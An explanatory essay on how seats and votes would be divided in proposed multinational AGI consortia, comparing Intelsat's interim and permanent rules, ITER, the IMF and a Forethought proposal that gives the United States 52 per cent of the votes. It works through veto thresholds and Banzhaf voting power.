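# Voting weights and board composition in proposals for a multinational AGI consortium

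## How international bodies share out seats and votes

In an AGI consortium, several governments would jointly own, fund or direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do for pay. No such consortium exists, but researchers have published several plans for one. Most borrow their voting rules from an older institution, such as the satellite operator Intelsat, the European physics laboratory CERN or the fusion project ITER.

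In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that bridge powers should join a multinational consortium. They use the term for countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese systems and risk data theft, restricted service and poor terms of trade, or it can hold back and fall further behind in productivity and military strength. Pooling resources would help because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so a group can share a bill that no single member could pay. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025.

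The leading state (the country furthest ahead in AI, which is the United States in most of these plans) needs partners less than the other members do. It would supply most of the hardware and could continue alone if it disliked the terms. If the charter gives it a majority of the votes, the consortium may amount to a national project with foreign investors. Giving it few votes might restrain it, provided it still agreed to sign the charter.

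### How far ahead the leading state is

Computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest part of the lead to measure. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China at 15 and the European Union at 5. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, and are based on a sample of large chip clusters as of May 2025. From Epoch's cluster data, Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million.

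Epoch AI has since made a broader estimate from customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese press article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models.

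The Chinese figures are the least reliable of these. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Corporate ownership complicates the American figure. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that date, so a charter that tied votes to compute would have to settle whether a company's chips count as its government's contribution.

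If votes were proportional to compute and the United States had 72 per cent of it, the country could pass a two-thirds vote alone. In a ten-member consortium with one vote per state, it would have a tenth of the votes. The plans would give it a share between these two, depending on a few choices in the charter.

### The choices in a charter

How an international body divides seats and votes depends first on its membership. ITER has seven members, CERN has 23, and the World Trade Organization includes most of the world's countries. Charters can also rank members by when they joined. Founding members, which sign the first agreement, may hold rights that later members lack.

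Negotiators must choose between equal and weighted votes. International law supports equal votes, since each state is sovereign. Carlos Romulo, a Philippine delegate at the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, thought the result absurd. He calculated that equal votes gave one Icelander the weight of 1,120 Americans (Lockwood Payton, 2010, *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*). Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a former head of UNESCO, countered in 1978 that the voters in such assemblies are states, not peoples. Romulo was defending the great powers' veto, but Lockwood Payton points out that, by population, India, Indonesia and Brazil had better claims to a veto than Britain or France.

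Once votes are unequal, they have to follow something. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its research group presents as a rough note drawn partly from conversations with language models, lists the main candidates:

- **Money.** World Bank votes follow shares of its capital. ITER's follow contributions, which gives the EU 45.6 per cent and each of the other six members 9.1.
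- **Use or trade.** Intelsat weighted votes by members' use of the satellite system, and commodity organisations weight them by imports and exports.
- **Economic size.** The International Monetary Fund (IMF) applies a formula built on GDP, openness (the sum of a member's current payments and receipts), the variability of its current receipts and net capital flows, and its reserves.
- **Population.** The Council of the European Union counts people alongside states, a double majority; other schemes give votes in proportion to the square root of population.

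Some organizations set voting weights purely by negotiation, as the EU did under the Treaty of Nice. Others let each member choose its own. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, describes early bodies such as the International Institute of Agriculture, where each state chose how much to contribute and received votes to match. An AGI consortium that sold votes this way without a ceiling would risk letting its richest member buy control. The IMF and the World Bank prevented members from choosing their own weights by tying votes to economic strength. Both also reduce the differences in weight by giving every member an equal number of basic votes, which together make up about 5 per cent of the total.

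The passing threshold, the share of votes or number of members that a decision needs, matters as much as the weights. If the threshold is *t* per cent, a member with *s* per cent of the votes can pass a decision alone when *s* is at least *t*. It has a veto, the ability to block a decision alone, when *s* is greater than 100 − *t*. Changes to the IMF's charter need 85 per cent, and the United States held about 17 per cent when Lockwood Payton wrote, so it was the only member that could block them alone. Several smaller states can still form a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a decision together, if their votes add up to more than 15 per cent. A high threshold therefore prevents a leading state from passing decisions alone but lets it block those that everyone else supports.

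Most bodies also have a board smaller than the full membership, so they need a way to allocate its seats. The UN Security Council reserves five of its 15 for permanent members, each with a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board keeps 13 for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22. At the IMF, the largest members have a director each, while small ones form groups that each elect one. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, fills some seats from outside government, with one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, divides its council into four chambers by interest. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of all council members and a majority in every chamber.

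The last element is the list of major decisions that need more than a simple majority. The World Bank's main lending arm makes most decisions by simple majority, but requires 75 per cent to increase its capital, 80 per cent to add directors and 85 per cent to amend its articles. ITER requires unanimity on its budget, its Director-General, its cost shares and new members. Forethought finds that the strictest rules usually concern money, security or changes to the charter. In a consortium whose leading state holds a majority, this list deserves more attention than the headline split of votes, because that state alone can decide anything not on the list.

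### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain why no combination of these choices satisfies everyone. Raising the voting threshold from a majority towards unanimity increases the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes, but it reduces what they call exploitation cost, the harm to members who lose the vote and must live with the result. They expect lower thresholds among states that resemble one another, and among rich states, which can be more patient. They attribute the problem less to great-power politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that is both quick and fair. They propose quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon.

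Delay would be unusually harmful in an AGI consortium, and members could lose a great deal by being outvoted. Abecassis and colleagues want rapid decisions because frontier AI keeps advancing, and they blame lengthy consensus-seeking for hampering some earlier projects. But a vote could force a leading state to share its best models or shut a small partner out of them. By Posner and Sykes's reasoning, states with this much at stake in such an unequal group will hold out for high voting thresholds, which would slow decisions.

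Nineteenth-century diplomats generally assumed that no state could be bound against its will, so unanimity was the norm. Technical unions were the first to relax this rule, because they had narrow remits and expert staff. Weighted voting spread among commodity organisations after the First World War, and the IMF and the World Bank adopted it in 1944. According to Forethought's summary, about 45 per cent of post-war organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Lockwood Payton's figures for unanimity are similar, with 68 of the 186 charters that had reliable data (about 37 per cent) providing for no other rule.

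These categories are cruder than they look, because many bodies rarely vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in decision by consensus, where a proposal passes if nobody objects. Lockwood Payton identifies 18 charters that provide for both consensus and a formal vote. All but the European Union's have members seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. The 18 include the charters of CERN and Intelsat, the two bodies that planners of an AGI consortium copy most.

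Lockwood Payton argues that formal votes matter even when none is taken, because delegates bargain knowing who would win. States that expect to lose a vote ask for consensus instead. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, developing countries had a majority and favoured simple majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Economic Community pressed for consensus and largely got it, since a treaty without the major powers would have been worth little. At the IMF, where rich states hold most of the votes, consensus was a concession to the other members, and sceptics doubt that it changes many outcomes. The statistical support for the argument is weak. Major powers helped found 78 per cent of the 18 bodies with consensus written into their charters and 59 per cent of the comparison group, but the sample is so small that the gap could be due to chance.

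In a survey of about 1,000 delegates by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, which Forethought summarises, organisations that decided by consensus scored lower on solving problems. The right to leave also protects weak states. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found exit clauses more often in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity, and interpret them as protection against later exploitation. An exit clause would give members of an AGI consortium little protection if they had to leave the models behind.

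### Vote share and voting power

A member's vote share is the percentage of all votes cast that it controls. Its voting power is how often its vote changes the result, and the two can differ widely. The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. A winning coalition is any group of members whose combined votes reach the passing threshold, and a member is critical to it if the coalition would lose without that member. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

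Take three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a threshold of 51.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure loses the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three marks, B one and C one, so they hold 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the power. C, with one vote, has as much power as B, with 49, because A needs only one of them to win, and B and C together cannot win without A.

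Small changes to the votes or the threshold can greatly change how power is divided. If one vote moves from B to A, A can win alone and holds all the power. If the votes stay as they were but the threshold rises to 67, A and B need each other and C is irrelevant, so A and B each hold 50% of the power and C holds none. Under unanimity, each holds a third.

The same arithmetic applies to ITER's shares. If ITER decided everything by a simple majority of weighted votes, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six members could outvote it only by all voting together. The EU would be decisive in 62 coalitions and each of the others in two, giving the EU about 84 per cent of the power with 45.6 per cent of the votes. Where ITER requires unanimity, the EU has one-seventh of the power, the same as every other member.

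The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies are more likely than rivals to vote together. It also leaves out influence exerted outside the vote. Powerful states can win over smaller ones with aid or loans, as Lockwood Payton notes, and a state that owns most of the chips can threaten to withdraw them. This omission is serious for a leading state, whose influence the index probably understates.

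Proposals for an AGI consortium differ on who should belong and how votes should be divided. Forethought, using Intelsat as its model, has proposed giving the leading state a majority of the votes. Those who favor CERN as a model prefer equal votes. Abecassis and colleagues propose a consortium of bridge powers without the United States or China. The MAGIC plan calls for a single worldwide body.

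## Intelsat, where the largest user held most of the votes

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under interim rules that gave the Americans a majority of the votes. Permanent rules replaced these in 1973 and capped every member at 40 per cent of the votes. Forethought's plan for giving the leading state control of an AGI consortium draws mainly on the interim period.

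### Comsat and the choice of partners

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson responded with a report recommending a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union led in crewed flight, but the Americans were ahead in communications satellites and expected a quick success there.

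Washington also wanted to prevent AT&T from building a global satellite system first. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States, and in 1960 it had told regulators that it planned such a system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries because most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and could reach developing countries through simpler stations. It hoped to win those countries over before they turned to Moscow.

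In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress authorised a private, profit-making company to build the system with foreign partners. Opponents filibustered the bill in the Senate for several weeks. According to a State Department official interviewed by the COMSAT History Project, they stopped only when the administration agreed to extra hearings on foreign policy.

The company was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Its board had 15 directors, all American citizens. Telephone and telegraph carriers that owned shares elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. Carriers could own up to half the stock, but no carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats.

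The government appointed only a fifth of Comsat's board, but the Act required the President to supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies. A declassified memo from the National Archives, written after October 1967, recommended instructing Comsat to vote against a proposal on regional satellites. Intelsat's largest shareholder was therefore a private company whose vote the government expected to direct when foreign policy was at stake.

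Within a month of the Act, Washington had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. Forethought gives three reasons. The Soviet Union might have used UN talks to cause delay. The Americans wanted weighted votes, and they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. They also thought the hardest opposition would come from European governments with cable and radio networks to protect, and preferred to deal with those governments directly. They assumed developing countries would accept American terms later.

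The Europeans negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight, and the voting rules made these three countries useful to it.

### The interim rules of 1964

The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, its share of ownership and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres as well as international ones, which raised the American estimate because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

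The annex lists 19 prospective members. The United States had 61.0 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. The members voted in an Interim Communications Satellite Committee. A member needed a quota of 1.5 for its own seat, and smaller members could combine their quotas to share a seat.

New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but together they could take no more than 17 per cent. The American share, which started at 61.0 per cent, could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of that, or 50.63 per cent. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5 per cent. The starting figure appears to be an error, since the United States could then have fallen to 49.9 per cent and lost its majority.

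The Committee was to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could pass these alone. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required the votes of the largest member plus 8.5 more.

Fourteen listed matters had a higher threshold, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users, the terms for new members and Comsat's fee as manager. Approval required support from members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5, which initially meant 73.5 votes. All members except the United States had 39 votes in total, so none of these matters could pass if the United States opposed it.

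This veto did not require a majority of the votes. If the largest member holds *s* per cent, a listed decision needs *s* + 12.5 per cent, and the other members together hold 100 − *s* per cent. They can pass the decision without the largest member only if 100 − *s* is at least *s* + 12.5, so the largest member has a veto whenever its share is above 43.75 per cent. The cap on newcomers' quotas kept the American share well above that.

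The United States needed some European support to reach the 12.5-vote margin. Canada (3.75 votes), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) could together supply only 8.5. Britain, France and West Germany could each supply the remaining four alone, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. The 15 European members, with 30.5 votes, could block a listed decision only if they stayed almost completely united.

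On some of these matters, the margin fell to 8.5 if the Committee had not decided after 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply that margin without any European votes. They could also form a quorum with the United States, so a European boycott would not have stopped the Committee from meeting.

The treaty applies the lower margin to satellites, budgets, contracts and launches only where they concern the first satellites and basic global coverage, a limit that Forethought's description omits. Later improvements always needed the higher margin of 12.5, as did Comsat's fee. The Europeans could delay the first system but not stop it, and they kept more influence over what came afterwards.

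That influence was less secure than it looked because the margin was a fixed number of votes, while the founding members' quotas shrank as new members joined.

| | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founding members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| **Needed for a listed decision** | **73.5** | **63.1** |
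| **Needed after 60 days, where allowed** | **69.5** | **59.1** |

Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European allies could supply 12.5 votes, and the United States no longer needed the support of any European member. At the full 17 per cent, newcomers could have supplied those votes by themselves. A charter that copied the 12.5 rule without fixing its membership would give the larger allies the same protection, which they could lose as new members joined.

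Few of these calculations were tested because, according to Forethought, the Committee made most decisions unanimously. Lockwood Payton's argument implies that the rules would still have shaped the bargaining.

Comsat also had influence because, besides casting the American votes, it managed the system for all the members. It prepared budgets, recommended satellite designs, ran the tenders and signed the contracts. The Committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, and the 12.5 rule applied to that approval. But the Committee was voting on proposals that Comsat had written, and Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed anything.

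Intelsat built its network quickly. It launched that satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### What the United States gave up

In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans had won a promise to renegotiate. The treaty required the Committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would bargain from a better position later. Forethought writes that the American negotiators wanted to prolong the interim period as long as they could.

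The interim rules had no expiry date, so the United States kept its majority for as long as negotiations were deadlocked. Governments aimed to replace the rules by January 1970, but the rules stayed in force until new ones took effect. They ended on 12 February 1973, according to the Dutch government's record of the interim agreement (1964). For an AGI consortium, a promise to renegotiate would be much stronger if the leading state's special rights lapsed on a fixed date.

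Abbott Washburn, who chaired the American delegation in the later stages of the Intelsat talks, described them in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected to finish in one conference, but agreement took 27 months. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and most wanted it to become truly international. Washburn called the early organisation "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the delegates settled the text in May 1971.

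The permanent treaty, the INTELSAT agreement (1971), set up four organs. One was an executive staff that answered to the Board of Governors, and the other three decided by vote.

| Organ | Members | Votes | Threshold for matters of substance | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member governments | One each | Two-thirds of those present and voting | General policy, treaty amendments, findings on rival systems |
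| Meeting of Signatories | The bodies that invested, such as Comsat | One each | Two-thirds of those present and voting | General rules on access and charges, limits on capital |
| Board of Governors | About 20 large investors or groups, plus up to five regional groups | By use of the system, up to 40 per cent | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Satellites, budgets, contracts, rates |

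The treaty gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought's summary describes voting there as weighted by usage. Only the Board kept weighted voting. The Board still held most of the power because it bought the satellites and set the rates, while the Assembly could only offer views and recommendations on general policy. Developing countries gained a better route to the Board, since five or more small investors from one region could share a governor however little they had invested.

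Votes on the Board were based on actual use of the satellites, excluding most purely domestic traffic. If a member's use would have given it more than 40 per cent of the votes, the treaty divided the excess equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States accounted for half the use on a board of 21, it would lose ten percentage points and each of the other 20 governors would gain half a point, a much larger proportional increase for a small investor than for Britain.

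The cap ended the American majority but would not by itself have ended the American veto, because a member with 40 per cent of the votes can always keep the others below the required two-thirds. The treaty removed that veto by also allowing a decision to pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they held. On a board of 24, this meant 21 governors could overrule the United States, which needed the support of three other governors to block a decision.

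Under the same clause, the United States could pass a decision only with the support of at least three other governors, who needed to hold nearly 27 per cent of the votes among them. It also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because all but three of the governors were enough for a quorum. Its 40 per cent of the votes therefore gave it less power to block decisions on the Board than its 17 per cent at the IMF gave it to block changes to the IMF's charter.

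Comsat also gradually lost its position as manager. The treaty gave it a six-year contract, which ran to 1979. In the meantime a Secretary General handled finance and administration, with no authority to supervise Comsat. A Director General answerable to the Board then took over. He had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so Comsat might still get some of it, but the treaty reserved none for it.

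Washburn wrote that Comsat accepted all this because its managers were forward-looking and saw change as inevitable, with more countries building ground stations and joining every year. As the American negotiator, he had reason to present the outcome favorably. Forethought's explanation gives more weight to timing. Washington had made the decisions that mattered most to it early, while it held a majority, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, so later influence mattered less to it.

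### Rival systems and the power to leave

The third American concession was on competing satellite systems. The United States entered the talks wanting a single global system, while European governments wanted the freedom to launch their own satellites. Under the compromise, Article XIV(d), members planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would judge whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would cause significant economic harm. The Assembly's findings were only recommendations, and the negotiators argued for a long time over penalties but agreed on none.

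Europe still had no reliable rocket, so Washington could apply pressure outside the voting rules. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, assured Comsat's president that the United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of the Assembly had approved it. The Assembly's recommendation would not be binding, but it would determine whether the Europeans could count on an American rocket. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that the Assembly would reach two-thirds against American opposition, even though the United States would have one vote among about eighty. European governments approved their own launcher, Ariane, in 1973.

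In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that members' ability to force such changes depends on how much competition an international institution faces. If members can get the same service elsewhere, a dissatisfied one can credibly threaten to leave, and the institution has to adjust. The original distribution of votes can survive long after the balance of power has shifted if the alternatives are poor.

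His clearest comparison is between the World Bank and the IMF. Japan campaigned for more influence in both from the early 1980s and got it much faster at the Bank. Many donors can give development aid, but there are strong reasons to handle financial crises through a single global fund. At the IMF, founding members have tended to keep more votes than their economies would justify. Leaving does not always bring reform. The United States threatened in 1984 to withdraw from UNESCO and then left, but serious changes came only in 1999.

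Lipscy includes Intelsat among his cases, and the theory fits much of its history. In 1964 the Europeans had no alternative and accepted a combined 39 votes for all members except the United States. By 1969 a European system was a prospect, and they obtained much more. But Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade after its founding, so the Americans made their concessions before any serious rival existed. The 1964 promise to renegotiate may explain those concessions just as well as the threat of exit does. The two explanations are hard to separate because the promise rested on the expectation that others would catch up.

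The theory is more persuasive for the 1980s, when the United States was the member with the best alternative. Roughly half of Intelsat's traffic began or ended there, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, and only the American routes were busy enough to attract a major competitor. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*, a law article on Article XIV(d), describes five companies that applied to run private satellites between the United States and either Europe or Latin America.

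American law had permitted additional satellite systems since the 1962 Act, if the national interest required them. By September 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, had approved separate private systems, and American companies were benefiting from the escape clause that Europeans had demanded as protection against American dominance. Washburn told Seavey that the United States could go ahead even if the Assembly found that the systems would harm Intelsat. He thought that doing so would offend most of the 110 members, but that nobody could expel the United States.

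Regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat were also taking business from Intelsat, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over most telephone calls between fixed points. By 1996, Pfeifenberger and Houthakker had found in *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services* that Intelsat's market share was falling rapidly around the world in every service, and concluded that Intelsat could no longer act as a monopoly.

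Competition also undermined the arrangement between rich and poor members. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when rivals forced prices down on busy routes, developing countries paid less too. Forethought argues that rich members lost interest in supporting Intelsat on these terms, and that the end of the Cold War removed Washington's political reason for doing so. In 1997 the Clinton administration was pressing for a restructuring that Gleason, a Commerce Department official, described to Congress as "pro-competitive". The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

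## The case for giving the leading state a majority of votes

In a March 2025 report, Forethought argued that Intelsat's interim terms could also work for AGI. It reasoned that any feasible plan has to appeal to the US government, and that weighted votes would leave the United States in primary control while giving allies a real say. The report did not claim that governments should build AGI together, and it left membership and vote shares for later work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) specifies both and includes a plain-English draft treaty for a body named "Intelsat for AGI".

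The philosopher Will MacAskill, who developed the proposal, presents it as work in progress from research he does not plan to continue. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but includes them because a concrete plan is easier to criticise and because leaders might need one quickly if the political mood suddenly changed.

### Nine founders and their shares

Five of the nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry and so have some leverage over anyone trying to build AGI. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes chip-making equipment that nobody can currently replace.

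Taiwan should also be a founder by that test, since its chipmaker TSMC is just as hard to replace. MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, as it does at the World Trade Organization, and might get its equity at a discount in return for chip factories. China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, but the draft treaty invites China and the European Union to join later.

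Members buy equity, and votes follow equity.

| Holder | Share of equity (per cent) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Apparently none for non-members |
| Later members, including companies | 23 | Countries only |

A country in good standing is one that keeps to the consortium's limits on training frontier models and receives benefits in return, whether or not it joins. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay far more than any other member. Later members would buy their 23 per cent in stages, which would help finance successive training runs. The proposal does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their 15 per cent.

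That division would affect who sits on the board, because every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment sends a representative. If the eight countries shared equally, each would have just under 2 per cent and so get a seat, but a split by economic size could leave New Zealand without one.

Companies can invest and take profits, but they have no votes or board seats. MacAskill wants their capital and hopes a stake would make them more willing to accept the plan, but a board made up only of governments would have more legitimacy. Excluding companies from votes also means that a country gains no votes merely because its companies own most of the world's chips. However, members may contribute goods and services as well as money, so they would still have to agree on the value of contributions such as a data centre.

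MacAskill expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and wants the consortium to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Abecassis and colleagues project a far lower cost of $6.6 billion for 2028, though the two estimates may count different costs. Sharing costs is one of the main reasons for Washington to want partners, but it could easily pay the lower figure alone.

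### The decisions that need allied support

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty lists these major decisions:

- which company or companies will develop AGI under contract
- limits on the model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave (these should, for example, prevent it from being loyal to one country or person)
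- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need to run it
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the consortium's agreements

A separate clause requires a supermajority to approve the policy that sets safety conditions for developing more capable models.

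The treaty text requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but, unlike the proposal it accompanies, does not also require the agreement of six founders. MacAskill does not explain the difference. Smaller founders would lose considerable influence without the second requirement, because a country like New Zealand counts as much as the United States when founders are counted but has very little weight when equity is counted.

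Excluding a willing investor requires a supermajority, so the United States could not keep China out with its own votes alone.

The treaty's list of major decisions omits some important matters, including budgets and charges to users, both of which Intelsat protected. Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the consortium approved and could check that the model would not automate AI research. The consortium could change that limit as technology improved. Since the treaty does not list this as a major decision, the United States could apparently raise or lower the limit on everyone else's research by itself. The treaty introduces its list with "include", so negotiators could argue that other matters belong on it, but a small founder would be unwise to rely on that.

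### Why a minority stake might be enough for allies

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a consortium can deliver most of its benefits even if the allies influence only a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and the project less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

MacAskill expects most of the gains from a multinational consortium to come from at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and from a check on the leading state's ability to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them, and even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. For either gain, allies need a vote on what the AI will obey and when anyone may use it, but not on routine purchases or hiring.

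The argument also depends on what would happen without a consortium. MacAskill thinks an American government project would be less bureaucratic and might find it easier to keep its models secure, but no other country would have formal power to restrain it. Regulated private companies would innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would race each other and might have weaker security. A UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

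The argument for giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes rests mainly on a comparison with an American project. MacAskill expects the United States to dominate AGI, through either its government or its companies, if no consortium forms. An ally that turned down a minority stake would then have no vote. He is therefore predicting what the US government would accept, and does not claim that the split is fair.

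Forethought's earlier report gives a reason to doubt the prediction. The United States did not need its allies' technology to build satellites, but American AI developers rely on ASML and TSMC. The report acknowledges that this strengthens the allies' position, and warns that they might slow the talks by holding out for better terms. MacAskill wants them to use the advantage, and suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first and then bargain with Washington together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

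His case to Washington, by contrast, is that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. The plan would also secure chip supplies and attract foreign researchers who might hesitate to help one country gain total control. Both accounts can be true, because the allies can restrain the US only on the listed decisions, leaving it dominant on the rest.

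### A coalition as protection against dictatorship

The fear of dictatorship comes from a scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If developers can make AI systems follow their intentions, the board of the first successful project would decide what AGI obeys. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the project might gain a lead that no other government could challenge, which would make its board in effect a world government. Nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. Forethought argues that this possibility makes certain rules more attractive, but does not claim that they are best overall.

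In a coalition, other governments can resist if one member becomes authoritarian. A footnote illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which a democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions at any time. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all *n* leaders have such ambitions is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 20 per cent for one country and 0.16 per cent for four.

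The model treats each leader's ambitions as independent, although political movements often spread between allied democracies. It also depends heavily on *n*. For any decision that the United States can make with its own 52 per cent, *n* is one and the coalition adds no protection. The calculation therefore supports a long list of major decisions, but not an American majority on everything else.

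MacAskill makes another argument that does not rely on this arithmetic. He told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that countries writing an AI's constitution together would all want the AI to refuse to help an American leader seize power. If the refusal worked, it would protect Americans as well as allies. The draft treaty makes limits on the model specification a major decision, so the allies would have some influence over this safeguard.

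The case for restricting control to democracies is more controversial. Forethought first questions the feasibility of a body open to all countries on democratic terms, because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power. It then compares how many people would be represented. Moving from one ruler to a democracy of a hundred million people increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, and extending representation from hundreds of millions to the world's eight billion adds only about one more. This comparison assumes that the range of moral views represented matters most. People outside the coalition could reasonably care more about whether anyone in it is accountable to them.

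The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a consortium, which would supply the safeguard, the figure was lower but still nearly a third, at 31 per cent.

If every country had an equal vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which Forethought considers arbitrary and undemocratic. If votes instead followed current population, the fastest-growing country could take control, since AGI might make rapid population growth possible through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Forethought therefore prefers unequal, fixed weights, though it concedes that these could become badly disproportionate over time.

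### The promise to renegotiate

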